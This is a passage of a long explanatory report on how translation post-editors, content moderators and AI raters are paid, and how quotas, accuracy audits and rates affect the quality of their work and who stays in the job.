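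The word rate was €0.08 for full post-editing and €0.03 for light, based on an average Belgian translation rate of €0.10. The time rate was €30 an hour, an average rate for revision. The edit-based rate ran from €0.01 a word for unchanged text to €0.10 for text changed by 75 percent or more. Nearly all the students' work fell into the €0.04 band.

| Payment method | Full post-editing, 196 words | Light post-editing, 234 words |
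|---|---|---|
| By the word | €15.68 for everyone | €7.02 for everyone |
| By the minute | Average €8.63, from €2 to €32.50 | Average €5.15, from €0.50 to €25 |
| By edits | Average €8.62, from €7.84 to €15.68 | Average €9.83, from €9.36 to €18.72 |

The range for time-based pay is so wide because the recorded times for the product description ran from just over four minutes to about 65. Girletti and Lefer suggest that the slowest students may have left the editing window open or searched for more terms. The fastest times are too short because they leave out the time students spent reading sentences they didn't change. Charging in 15-minute blocks widened the differences, since a student who took 15 minutes would earn €7.50 and one who took 16 minutes would earn €15.

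Edit-based pay hardly varied, and where it did, the cause was an arbitrary threshold. Students changed between 8 and 28 percent of the product description, and the price per word doubled above 25 percent. One percentage point of that text is about two words, so a student just below the threshold could have doubled their pay by substituting a couple of synonyms. The edit-based scale also paid more on average for the light job, the kettle instructions, than for the full one, because the instructions were longer and the scale had no lower rate for light post-editing.

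The averages are weak evidence of which method pays best in general, because they depend on the rates the teachers chose. Students spent an average of 17 minutes and 18 seconds on the product description, so the word rate's €15.68 is equivalent to about €54 an hour. An hourly rate of €54 instead of €30 would have matched the word rate on average.

Support for the word rate rose from four of 20 students before the calculations to ten of 15 afterwards, when none still chose payment by edits. Thirteen of the 15 who answered both times had changed their minds. Girletti and Lefer did not ask why, but they think the low amounts probably put students off being paid by edits. The word rate may have gained support because it paid almost twice as much as the alternatives on the product description.

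The two questions also differed. The first was about which method was best and fairest for agencies, clients and post-editors together, while the second was about which method the students would like to use in their own work. A student could think that payment by time is fairest and still prefer to charge by the word.

The exercise compared hypothetical earnings. The students did the editing before the class on payment methods, and nobody received the money, so the results cannot show whether a word rate would have made them skim, an hourly rate would have slowed them down, or edit-based pay would have led them to change more.

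Five students wrote essays proposing alternatives, including a word rate that rises with the difficulty of the text, a price range instead of a fixed quote, and pay based on both time and edits. If calculated from MateCat's records, pay based on time and edits would have paid a student nothing for reading a good sentence carefully and leaving it unchanged.

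## Hourly wages with quotas and accuracy scores in content moderation

Content moderators paid by the hour usually have a quota of items to finish each shift. Many also have an accuracy score, the share of their audited decisions that match the auditor's. The quota gives them a reason to hurry, and employers rely on the accuracy score to keep them from hurrying too much.

### From a flag to a score

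When someone uploads a post, software compares it with a database of known material, according to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. Other software looks for new violations, and users report posts. Many flagged posts then go into a queue for people to judge.

Newton (2019), in *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America*, gives an unusually detailed account of what happened next at Cognizant, a contractor that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Cognizant has since left the business, but newer accounts describe similar targets. Moderators there earned about $15 an hour. For one whom Newton calls Miguel, the system worked like this:

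1. Miguel opened the next post, decided whether it broke Facebook's rules and, if so, chose the rule it broke. He spent less than 30 seconds on each post and judged up to 400 a day.
2. Each week, Facebook picked 50 or 60 of his roughly 1,500 decisions at random.
3. An auditor at Cognizant, who earned $1 an hour more than Miguel, judged those posts again. If Miguel had rightly removed a post but chosen the wrong rule, he still got an error.
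4. Facebook's own employees rechecked some of the auditor's decisions, and the checks together produced Miguel's accuracy score.
5. Miguel could appeal against an error. If his score fell below Facebook's target of 95 percent, his job was at risk.

The random sample is an advantage over the pay schemes in post-editing, which give no credit for carefully approving a good sentence. Miguel's sample could include posts he had left up, so careful reading could improve his score even when he took no action.

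But 50 decisions are too few to judge one person by. Suppose an auditor would agree with 97 percent of all a moderator's decisions. If the score covered a weekly sample of 50, the moderator would still miss the 95 percent target about one week in five by chance. A moderator with a true agreement rate of 92 percent would hit the target almost one week in four. Averaging the scores over several months would make them much more reliable, but a careless moderator would then keep the job longer.

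Miguel had no formal quota, but managers watched his output and asked him to explain himself when it dropped into the 200s. He could raise his hand and ask a more experienced colleague about a difficult post, which might prevent an error but would take time.

### Targets in outsourcing contracts

Most moderators work for outsourcing companies, but the platforms largely decide how those companies measure the work. *The People Behind the Screens*, a 2025 report by the international trade union federation UNI Global Union, says platforms control training, review policies, software and performance measures. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without*, which draws on 38 interviews in India, describes workers who follow their clients' guidelines, have targets for both quality and quantity, and often decide within seconds.

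Facebook's largest known contract of this kind was with the consulting company Accenture. *The silent partner cleaning up Facebook for $500m a year*, a New York Times investigation republished by the Irish Times, put the value of Accenture's work for Facebook at $500 million or more a year. Accenture supplied over a third of Facebook's 15,000 reviewers. Its employees said the company could dismiss moderators who made mistakes more than 5 percent of the time, which matches the 95 percent accuracy target in Phoenix. Fifteen current and former employees said Accenture struggled to keep up with Facebook's hiring targets, performance goals and policy changes.

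An outsourcing company has its own reasons to enforce such targets strictly. When Newton was writing, Cognizant's overall accuracy was about 92 percent and had never stayed at 95 percent for long, so every moderator's errors added to its problem with its client, Facebook. Moderators told Newton that managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying it. Mark Graham, director of the labour research unit Fairwork, told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) that companies can easily move these jobs elsewhere, which creates "a race to the bottom" on wages and conditions.

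The price structure also matters because it determines who pays for extra care. Facebook and Accenture kept theirs secret, but suppose a platform needs decisions on 100,000 posts a day. The contractor needs 100 moderators if each reviews 1,000 posts, and 200 if each takes more care and reviews 500. If the platform pays a fixed price for the volume, the contractor pays for the extra moderators, but if the platform pays by the hour, it pays for them itself and has a reason to ask for a higher quota.

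Moderators seem to be rarely paid a set amount per item. The closest case in UNI Global Union's research comes from two moderators whose software let them switch off disturbing content. When they did, they received few or no tasks, and their employer treated them as inactive and did not pay them for that time. Their pay therefore depended on receiving items, though UNI does not report a rate per item.

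Large bonuses can work much like a piece rate. UNI found moderators who earned half their pay from bonuses for speed and output. If such a bonus were proportional to output, a moderator who worked 10 percent more slowly would lose 5 percent of their total pay. If the employer paid the bonus only to moderators who met the quota, the same moderator would lose half.

### TikTok moderators in Colombia

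The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) shows how a bonus of this second type can work. The Bureau interviewed nine current and former moderators in Bogotá who judged TikTok videos for Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company. Most of the targets they described were 900 to 1,000 videos a day. One moderator who handled longer videos, of up to a minute, had a target of 200 to 250, so the quotas varied somewhat with the type of work.

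Álvaro, one of the nine, had a target of 900 videos and about 15 seconds to view each. His base pay was 1.2 million pesos a month, slightly above Colombia's minimum salary. He could earn another 300,000, a quarter of that, by meeting targets for output, punctuality and accuracy, but he usually took home close to the base.

His shift ran from 6am to 3pm with two hours of breaks, which leaves seven working hours, or 28 seconds per video. That is more than the 15 seconds he mentioned, perhaps because he also needed time to choose the rule and load the next video. A video that took him two minutes would use up the time for about four videos.

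Álvaro once finished only 700 videos in a shift, which would have meant an average of 36 seconds on each. Teleperformance gave him a disciplinary notice for "work avoidance", and he said that anyone with such a notice got no bonus that month. Spending eight extra seconds per video for one day could therefore cost him up to 300,000 pesos.

All-or-nothing bonuses also create uneven pressure. A moderator who is ten videos short of the quota near the end of a shift has a strong reason to rush those ten. A moderator who loses the bonus to a disciplinary notice early in the month has only the threat of more discipline as a reason to work fast or accurately until the next month.

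Álvaro also had an accuracy target, so he could not click through the videos at random. But he could count his output as he worked, whereas he would learn about an error only if an auditor happened to check that video. The multitasking argument predicts that people in this position will favour speed. The Bureau's interviews show that the moderators felt this pressure, but nobody rechecked their decisions to see how many were wrong.

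Some moderators usually received the bonus, one called it impossible to get, and two said they had missed it despite meeting their targets or being among the best in their department. TikTok and Teleperformance did not answer the detailed allegations, but both issued statements about their commitment to staff wellbeing. TikTok also said it was expanding its support for moderators.

Conditions in Colombia may have changed since then. Teleperformance signed a global agreement with UNI in late 2022, and its moderators in Colombia have since secured a collective agreement. But in *Social media moderators' lives are getting worse* (2025), the Bureau reported similar allegations of low pay and punishing targets at a Teleperformance site in Ghana that moderated for Meta. Teleperformance replied that base pay there was more than double the minimum wage, and Meta said its contracts require suppliers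 to pay more than the local industry standard.

### What moderators in India skip

The best evidence of how quotas affect decisions comes from India. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas interviewed 16 moderators for *To let content be or not be* (2025) and watched some of them work through screen-sharing. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in the study routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about 19 seconds per item, or 17 with an hour of breaks. Their employers also expected at least 95 percent accuracy.

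The moderators often chose whatever took the least time. On one platform, removing a post or ending a live stream took two steps, while de-ranking, which makes a post less visible, took four. If each step took three seconds, de-ranking would take 12 of the 19 seconds and removal would take six. A 28-year-old woman who moderated audio told the researchers that she would "never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

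This shortcut can make moderation too lenient or too strict. In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025), an article about their study, Chatterjee and colleagues explain that the audio moderator skipped posts flagged for de-ranking, so impersonations and other such posts often stayed fully visible until another moderator dealt with them. According to the University of Queensland, moderators on some platforms were more likely to remove problematic posts completely when de-ranking would have been enough.

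An accuracy score might not reveal the skipping, because an audit like the one in Phoenix samples decisions that moderators have made, and a skipped post has no decision to check. To detect skipping, a platform would have to look at which posts moderators pass over and how long those posts wait.

Moderators under time pressure also followed software without considering context. One moderator removed every word that a tool had highlighted, whether or not it broke a rule. The quota doesn't fully explain this case, because her supervisor had told her to make sure none of the highlighted words remained. Other moderators reduced long guidelines to a short personal list of obvious violations. Such a list would help with easy posts but fail on those that need judgement, which are the reason for employing people as moderators.

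The researchers observed the work and saw some of the shortcuts themselves, which makes this study stronger than one based on interviews alone. But it covered only 16 people, had no comparison group on a lower quota, and did not measure error rates. Chatterjee and colleagues say there is little data on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions.

Platforms could investigate how quotas affect accuracy with records they may already have, such as the time spent on each decision and audit results. But comparing quick decisions with slow ones could make slow work look careless, because difficult posts take longer and probably produce more errors. A better test would be to give randomly chosen moderators a lower quota on the same queue and have experts recheck samples of everyone's work without knowing who had which quota.

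The researchers suggest making removal and de-ranking take the same number of steps, so that moderators would have no reason to choose between them by speed. This would not require lower quotas. The researchers also propose putting similar violations in the same queue and making the rules quicker to look up. These changes would probably cost less than hiring more moderators, but they wouldn't help with a post that needs two minutes of thought.

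### Predicting the auditor

The accuracy score creates its own distortion by giving moderators a reason to predict the auditor's decision. Miguel called the score fake and told Newton that a decision to allow "the obvious sale of heroin" would count as correct if the auditor agreed.

A moderator's score can differ from their true accuracy because the auditor also makes mistakes. If a moderator and an auditor each make the right choice 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on whether to leave a post up or take it down 82 percent of the time. They are both right on 81 percent of posts and both wrong on 1 percent, so the moderator scores 82 percent. A moderator who never made a mistake would score only 90 percent, because the auditor would be wrong about the rest. For two equally accurate people to agree on 95 percent of posts, each would have to be right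 about 97.4 percent of the time.

If a moderator and the auditor who checks their decisions tend to make the same mistakes, the accuracy score will be too high. Both might misread a rule in the same way, or lack the same piece of local knowledge. A score of 92 percent therefore doesn't mean that 8 percent of the decisions were wrong.

Moderators have the most reason to set aside their own judgement when they know something the auditor doesn't. *Inside content moderation* (2025), from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, mentions a hand gesture that signals approval in some countries but is offensive in Brazil. A Brazilian moderator who sees a photo of someone making this gesture at a classmate might recognise it as bullying. If four out of five auditors would take the gesture as friendly, leaving the photo up has an 80 percent chance of matching the auditor's decision, compared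 with 20 percent for removing it. Removing the photo would therefore probably lower the moderator's score, even though their knowledge of Brazil is valuable to the platform.

An appeal could correct this, but appeals take time, and Cognizant had made them harder by requiring a more experienced colleague's approval before an appeal could reach the auditor. Some moderators tried to pressure the auditors instead. One former auditor told Newton that moderators threatened him in the car park five or six times in a year, and that he began bringing a gun to work.

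Moderators could also lose points by following instructions that had since changed. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated message was at the top of their internal news feed. During events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and then, a few hours later, to leave it up. Moderators who had seen only the first message could not have avoided the mistake by reviewing the video more carefully.

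Measuring agreement with an auditor still makes sense in many cases, because platforms want everyone to apply the same rules, including rules that a moderator dislikes. Miguel thought a post calling for the sterilisation of autistic people was offensive, but Facebook's policy at the time allowed it, so removing it would have counted as an error. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) describes the ideal as two people always reaching the same decision on the same post. It presents weekly audits as a way to find wrong decisions, and says the company audits its auditors too.

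A moderator who correctly predicts the auditor's decision also judges the post correctly, as long as the auditor knows the rules, understands the context and has enough time. An auditor with a tight quota might approve most of the moderator's decisions, which would raise the moderator's score without changing the decisions. It would help if auditors judged posts without seeing the moderator's decision. Mixing in posts with agreed answers would also help, and could test both auditors and moderators.

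### The case for targets

Facebook denied that it made reviewers rush. In *Hard Questions*, it called quotas a common misconception and said it did not require reviewers to evaluate "any set number of posts". Later that year, in reply to a newspaper story, Facebook (2018) insisted that the people enforcing its policies were "focused on accuracy, not quotas".

Newton's account partly supports this, since Miguel had no quota and Facebook told its contractors to put accuracy first. Josh Sklar, a former Accenture moderator, told The New Republic that managers never really gave him a specific quota. He still made 500 to 700 decisions a day before he burned out, or about one every 41 to 58 seconds over eight hours. But a moderator who has to explain a low count effectively has an unwritten target. The denials also came before the accounts from Colombia and India, and they concerned a company other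 than TikTok.

Facebook's spokeswoman told Newton that the moderators' stories did not reflect the everyday experience of most of its contractors. Five workers who volunteered to speak to Newton said, with their boss beside them, that they felt safe and supported, and one said most of what they saw was mild. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers* (2019), Osofsky, then Facebook's vice president of global operations, acknowledged that there would be cases of dissatisfaction or hardship and promised to keep enforcing the company's expectations of its contractors.

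The practical argument for some kind of target is the amount of work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants* reported more than three million flagged items a day on Facebook alone, when 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. If moderators had reviewed every item and worked five days a week, each would have needed to finish about 280 per shift. Doubling the time per item would have required another 15,000 people or left posts waiting longer, so extra time spent on an insult could have delayed the review of a threat of violence.

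Employers also need to know that people on an hourly wage are working. Chloe, a former moderator in Phoenix, told Newton that some colleagues looked up conspiracy theories online instead of doing their jobs. A record of output would help managers notice this, and it could also show when they were dividing the work unfairly. One moderator in Portugal told UNI that some people handled three or four times as much content as others, because the evening shift had more posts and fewer staff.

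These are good reasons to measure output and plan staffing around a typical speed, but they do not justify taking away a month's bonus for one slow day or expecting the same speed however difficult the posts are.

### UNI's survey and its proposals

UNI Global Union surveyed 206 moderators around the world and interviewed more than 40 in six countries. The survey percentages it published cover mental health, training and the kind of material moderators see. For example, 81 percent said their employer should do more to support their mental health. UNI's findings on quotas and bonuses come from the interviews, so they cannot show how common the worst conditions are. UNI also campaigns for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more willing to take part.

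The interviews describe specific ways moderators save time. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people had to watch at double or triple speed and skip meals and toilet breaks to keep up. At one site, moderators watched two streams at once. A Colombian moderator complained that managers demanded more speed and then punished people for missing a quality standard that changed every month.

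Quotas also discouraged moderators from protecting themselves. Some platforms let them blur disturbing images, but workers said the blurring hid details they needed for labelling, and their performance figures fell when they used it, so many left it off.

UNI's main proposals on pay and targets are:

- no quotas for the most disturbing material, and no performance measures that discourage blurring
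- quotas for other material that vary with its complexity
- people, not automated systems, judging performance, with a right to challenge automated decisions about pay and dismissal
- targets that employers disclose when they hire someone
- enough staff for everyone to take breaks, and no penalties for going to the toilet
- living wages, so that moderators do not depend on bonuses

Quotas that vary with complexity are practical, since Teleperformance already had a lower target for longer videos. But length is a crude guide to difficulty, because a ten-second clip of an ambiguous joke can take longer to judge than a minute of obvious violence. A platform could instead time experienced moderators working without a quota on a sample from each queue, and base the expected speed on that.

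Removing quotas for disturbing material would be harder to organise, because a platform doesn't know for certain what a post contains until someone looks at it. It could use the software's prediction to sort posts into queues. UNI compares moderators with emergency dispatchers, who have no productivity targets when they return to work after a critical incident. UNI also wants to limit exposure to disturbing material to one hour a day. A queue that keeps ten people busy for eight hours would then need 80 people, each spending the other seven hours on something else. That might be worthwhile for their health, but someone would have to pay for the training and extra coordination.

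### Harder queues in 2026

Quotas matter more as software takes over the simpler decisions. Elton reports that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97 percent of them through automated detection. The rest could still be as many as 5.6 million videos, and people also have to judge videos that turn out to be acceptable.

Meta is also shifting content review to AI. AI was already doing half of this work in June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. The company hoped to raise the share above 90 percent for some formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). It plans to rely less on outside contractors, RTÉ reported.

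HIIG points out that the posts software leaves for people are often the most complex and distressing. Suppose a queue of 1,000 posts contains 800 easy ones that take 10 seconds each and 200 hard ones that take a minute. The average is 20 seconds, so a moderator could finish 1,440 posts in eight hours. If software handles 600 of the easy posts, the average for the rest rises to 35 seconds, and the same moderator can finish only about 820. An employer that kept the old quota would be demanding much faster decisions on harder material.

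People also check the software. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta says that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it, and that people continue to monitor its performance. People also make the final decision when a user appeals against losing an account. None of this shows how carefully people check AI decisions under a quota. The example of the Indian moderator who removed every highlighted word suggests that they may just accept those decisions.

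Meta reports that in early tests on sexual solicitation, the new systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. If the reviewers had 19 seconds for each post and would have done much better with a minute, part of the software's lead would come from the quota rather than from the limits of human ability.

Meta uses reviewers' decisions to train its systems, so if enough moderators remove posts because removal takes fewer steps than de-ranking, the software may learn to remove similar posts.

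## How pay affects who stays in reviewing

Pay can lower the quality of reviewing even if no reviewer changes how they work, because it affects who is willing to do the job. If buyers cannot tell careful reviewers from quick ones and pay both the same per item, the careful ones earn less per hour and have more reason to leave.

### Two post-editors at one price

Suppose Ines and Tom both post-edit for an agency at €0.06 a word. Ines compares every sentence with the original, works at 800 words an hour and finds 45 of the 50 errors in a 10,000-word job. Tom mostly reads the translation, works at 1,200 words an hour and finds 30. Each gets €600 for the job, so Ines earns €48 an hour and Tom earns €72.

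Tom and Ines could each earn €55 an hour teaching languages. That is less than Tom earns from reviewing but more than Ines does, so he stays and she leaves. If the agency used to split its work equally between them, they missed an average of 12.5 errors per 10,000 words. Now Tom does all the work and misses 20, even though he is as careful as before.

The agency could have kept Ines by paying €0.07 a word. That is €100 more per job, or less than €7 for each extra error she finds, which would be cheap for a medicine leaflet. But an agency that cannot tell her work from Tom's would have to pay him the extra €100 too. If it instead responds to complaints about quality by cutting the rate to €0.05, it loses the next most careful reviewer. At 1,000 words an hour, that reviewer's pay would drop from €60 an hour to €50, and they would leave to teach, while Tom would still earn €60.

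This is a form of adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in the used car market in 1970. Buyers who can't recognise a good car offer an average price, the owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars left on the market falls.

The example holds only if careful reviewing takes longer. If Ines could spot errors quickly enough to review 1,300 words an hour, she would earn €78 and stay. Piece rates can even help an employer keep its best workers. At Safelite, they made the most productive installers more likely to stay. Piece rates push out slow reviewers, including those who are slow because they are careful, though some may be slow for other reasons.

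### When buyers can tell the difference

A good reputation could keep Ines in reviewing, but only if someone notices Tom's errors and traces them to him, and the person who chooses the next post-editor knows about them. An agency often prevents this because the client sees only the agency's name.

Certification helps less. In Quebec, "certified translator" is a reserved title, and 92 percent of the translators who gave their details for *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) held it. A buyer can't learn much about a translator from a title that nearly all of them hold. Certification also shows only that a person can find errors, which Tom may be fully able to do when he looks.

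Buyers don't seem to be asking for more proof of quality either. In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), 18 percent of translation departments in companies and public bodies said they require ISO 17100, a general standard for translation services, from their suppliers. The share was 23 percent a year earlier.

Translators who work directly for clients have more room to negotiate and are usually paid better. Belgian freelancers told Girletti and Lefer that direct clients paid an average of €0.12 a word for translation and €48 an hour for revision, while agencies paid €0.10 and €38. But of the Belgians who post-edited, only 16 percent did so for direct clients and 80 percent for agencies. In Switzerland, the figures were 60 and 34 percent. The kind of selection that drove out Ines is therefore probably a greater risk in Belgium than in Switzerland.

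Working directly with clients doesn't guarantee that they will reward careful work. A Belgian manufacturer that orders a Polish manual, for example, may have nobody who can read it. The higher price that direct clients pay is also shrinking in Belgium, where they paid €0.13 a word for translation in 2018.

More senior freelancers do a larger share of their work for direct clients, according to ELIS Research. Experienced translators can therefore stop post-editing for agencies and still work as translators. A survey that covers only plans to leave the profession would miss those who do this.

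### Translators who refuse post-editing or think of leaving

In a 2022 survey by the Société française des traducteurs, the French translators' society, 57 percent of 1,204 respondents said they did not accept post-editing. Girletti and Lefer report that 54 percent of those who refused, or about 31 percent of all respondents, gave low rates as a reason. The next most common reason was that the work was uninteresting.

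A higher rate might not win back all of the 31 percent. Translators with plenty of other work can afford to refuse, and some might find post-editing too dull at any likely rate. Those who accepted it got about 20 percent of their business from it on average, so most did not rely on it.

The French survey and several later ones also asked whether people planned to stay or leave. The questions differ so much that the figures do not form a trend:

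| Survey | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2022 | Considering a change of career | 9% |
| Europe, 2025 | Considering ending their freelance work | 23% |
| Quebec, late 2025 | Thinking of leaving the profession because of AI | 29% |
| UK, 2025 | Intend to stay for at least five years | 66% |

The European figure comes from 654 freelancers, so about 150 people were thinking of stopping. Some of them might take a salaried job in translation. Most respondents planned to adapt in other ways, such as learning new skills or finding different clients. In Quebec, another 18 percent were undecided.

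The share of surveyed European freelancers with less than two years' experience who thought freelancing was a viable long-term career fell from 69 percent in 2024 to 41 percent in 2025. But these newcomers made up just 3 percent of the 2025 respondents, or about 20 people, so the 41 percent represents about eight of them. A much more reliable result is that more than half of all freelancers in the survey doubted that freelancing was viable in the long term.

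Freelance translators were even more pessimistic in the 2026 edition of the European survey. Only 41 percent of all freelancers now see a financially sustainable future, down from 64 percent three years earlier, according to Lara Translate's *Translating isn't just converting words from one language to another*, a summary of an article in *Le Monde*. Confidence fell most among those with two to five years' experience. They have had time to become useful post-editors, and most of them could still change career fairly easily.

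Reviewers may also leave gradually. *The Landscape for Linguists in 2026* (2026), a presentation by the UK's Chartered Institute of Linguists (CIOL), quotes the 2026 survey report on professionals who are adding consultancy and other services to their translation work. A translator who fills the week with consultancy no longer does post-editing but would not count as having left.

All these surveys reach people who are still doing the work. Girletti and Lefer point out that the number of freelancers answering the European survey fell by 29 percent between 2024 and 2025, and that those who have quit may be missing from it. Their absence would make morale look better than it is. On the other hand, unhappy translators may be more willing to respond, and some who say they intend to leave may stay.

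### The form of pay, its level and the amount of work

Translators mostly don't complain about how agencies calculate their pay, which suggests that the method isn't driving them out. The freelancers in Girletti and Lefer's survey preferred to charge by the hour for post-editing, and agencies often paid them by the word. They were still broadly satisfied with the common pricing methods, including the ones they would not have chosen, but they were unhappy with how little they were paid. When they explained why their income from particular services or clients disappointed them, they mentioned low rates 104 times, difficulty raising rates 46 times and irregular demand 27 times.

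Girletti and Lefer conclude that the level of pay matters more to freelancers than its form, though they add that people may have grown used to the prevailing payment methods. Level and form are easier to separate in the case of Ines and Tom. The table shows what each would earn per hour under four offers, and whether each would stay if they could earn €55 an hour elsewhere.

| Offer | Ines | Tom |
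|---|---|---|
| €0.06 a word | €48, leaves | €72, stays |
| €0.07 a word | €56, stays | €84, stays |
| €33 an hour | €33, leaves | €33, leaves |
| €60 an hour | €60, stays | €60, stays |

The form of pay determines the gap between what the two reviewers earn, while the level determines whether each earns enough to stay. If the hourly rate is low, both leave. The €33 is the average hourly rate that Belgian agencies paid for post-editing, based on reports from only seven freelancers. Anyone who post-edits more than about 550 words an hour would earn more at the Belgian average of €0.06 a word, which may be one reason freelancers tolerate word rates.

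Satisfaction with word rates also doesn't rule out selection, because the survey did not compare the answers of quick and careful people. Tom has good reason to be content with word rates. A slow, careful post-editor who complains about low rates might be describing a problem that the pricing method causes.

Hourly pay removes Ines's reason to leave. At €60 an hour, the agency keeps both reviewers for an average of €625 per 10,000 words, compared with €700 at €0.07 a word. But Ines invoices €750 and Tom €500 for files that look equally finished, so an agency that cannot see the difference in quality may decide that Ines is inefficient and send the next job to Tom.

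Comparing countries does not settle which matters more. In Switzerland, where hourly pay for post-editing is more common, 60 percent of respondents were satisfied with their income and 27 percent dissatisfied. In Belgium, 38 percent were satisfied and 49 percent dissatisfied. But Swiss freelancers also charged much more, had more direct clients, were more experienced on average and faced a higher cost of living.

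Reviewers also lose income when demand falls. If Ines has 30 paid hours a week at €60 an hour, she earns €1,800. If the client starts publishing some machine translations unchecked and her hours fall to 18, she earns €1,080 and would need €100 an hour to make up the difference. A client who is cutting back because the machine has improved is unlikely to agree to that rate.

Demand seems to be falling in many places. Half of the language companies in the 2025 European survey said their revenue had shrunk, by an average of 19 percent. Bowker and Rodrigues report that Canada's Translation Bureau, the government's translation service, has announced it will cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Too little work and low rates were the two most common reasons translators gave for considering leaving, according to the UK's Institute of Translation and Interpreting (ITI, 2026). But in a 2024 survey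 for the European Language Council, about 70 percent of 600 respondents said their rates had risen or held steady, and only 35.5 percent reported having less work.

Translators who are short of work accept lower rates, so agencies have less need to raise them. Translators who say they left because of low rates may therefore be describing an effect of falling demand. Job satisfaction is holding up better than income, at 64 percent in Belgium and 73 percent in Switzerland, mainly because people enjoy translation and the freedom of freelancing. Post-editing may reduce that enjoyment. According to Bowker and Rodrigues, a UK survey found that translators who did more post-editing tended to feel less fairly paid and less suited to their jobs.

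### Why moderators leave

Moderators usually earn an hourly wage, so a careful moderator and a quick one earn the same unless the careful one loses a bonus or the job for being slow. The full monthly bonus made up a fifth of what Álvaro, the TikTok moderator in Colombia, could earn. A strict quota can therefore push out careful moderators much as a piece rate does.

There is little good public data on how long moderators stay. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of moderators they have for each official EU language, and those moderators' qualifications and training, but not turnover figures. The percentages UNI Global Union published from its survey do not cover length of service either.

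A turnover figure alone does not show how much pay affects who stays. A hypothetical site with 100 moderators loses 60 in a year, a turnover of 60 percent. Of those, 25 reach the end of a fixed contract, 10 lose their jobs for missing targets, 15 can no longer face the material and 10 find better-paid work. A higher wage could have kept only the 10 who found better-paid work and perhaps a few of those who left because of the material.

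There is more evidence that moderators are distressed than that they leave for better wages. Most moderators in UNI's survey wanted more mental health support. Performance pay can add to the distress by giving moderators a reason to view disturbing images unblurred, so that they can keep up their performance figures. If a moderator eventually quits because of those images, the pay scheme is partly responsible.

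Job insecurity affects moderators regardless of how well they work. When Cognizant left the moderation business, no moderator there could keep their job by scoring high on accuracy. Many departures are also involuntary because of the recent cuts at TikTok and Meta. Short contracts waste experience too, because by the time a moderator has learned a long rulebook, they may have only a few months left to use it.

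Distress and insecurity probably explain more departures than the wage does, but this judgement is based on workers' accounts. An outsourcing company could test the role of distress by comparing resignation rates between disturbing and mild queues at the same site, where the wage and contracts are the same. If the rates were equal, the disturbing material would be a less likely explanation.

### Whether the leavers are more skilled

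Several findings suggest that post-editing is losing experienced people. ELIS Research says that experienced freelancers are leaving the industry, although its survey does not follow the same people from year to year and so cannot show this directly. ITI reports that experienced translators in its survey were less engaged with post-editing. In the French survey, word rates for post-editing were especially common among young, inexperienced translators, possibly because translators with more bargaining power avoid such rates.

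Some of the departures have little to do with pay. Nearly half of the Quebec translators who gave their details had more than 20 years' experience, and many must be approaching retirement.

It is also unclear how much more accurate experienced reviewers are. In Savoldi and colleagues' study, professionals made more corrections than high-school students, but in Ford's study, professionals missed more of the planted errors than students did. Neither study compared beginners with veterans in the same job.

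Buyers do not appear to pay much extra for experience, at least in subtitling and dubbing. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 translators in 2022 for *Working Conditions of Audiovisual Translators in Europe* and found only a limited correlation between experience and income. Perhaps buyers cannot see what experience adds, in which case veterans have a good reason to go elsewhere. Or perhaps experience adds little after the first few years, and losing a veteran matters less than it seems.

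Losing experienced people could still do harm later, because they train the next generation. Of the 48 Quebec translators who could supervise a student placement, 23 were less willing or no longer willing to do so because of AI.

Translation companies may already have the records needed to find out whether people who stop accepting post-editing are better at it than those who stay. A company like TranslateMedia, where a second linguist revised every text, could compare how many errors its revisers found in each group's work. It would need to use texts from well before people left, since those who have decided to go may already have stopped rereading.

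## How people who rate and correct AI output are paid

Raters' pay varies far more than that of post-editors or moderators. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters are offering attorneys $400 an hour to help train AI models. A 2025 Communications Workers of America survey of 160 US data workers found a median wage of $15 an hour. Both kinds of work are usually paid by the hour, but some employers limit how many minutes they pay for on each task.

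### Comparisons, corrections and checklists

Raters still compare and score answers, but AI companies now also pay for more detailed work. A feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, which 科技迷M (2026) published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己*, traces this to a worry that chatbots trained on people's ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. Programming was an exception, because software can test whether code runs. Most other work has no such test, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what a good answer must contain.

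The feature draws on interviews with more than 30 workers, who described several kinds of task:

- writing a rubric, which is a checklist for grading answers to a particular question
- grading a chatbot's answers against a rubric, or checking someone else's rubric
- writing an ideal answer, sometimes with every step of the reasoning
- finding a "stumper", a request that the model gets wrong

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back. A lawyer's rubric might require the answer to give the correct deadline, list the documents to keep, and not advise withholding rent. A grader marks each item yes or no. With a good rubric, the grader may not need a law degree. But if the rubric says only "gives the correct deadline", the grader has to look up the deadline.

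Expert reviewers also correct answers directly. A doctor might change a dose, or a programmer might fix a security flaw in code that runs. As in post-editing, an expert who checks an answer carefully and finds nothing wrong has no correction to show for the work.

### From the AI company to the rater

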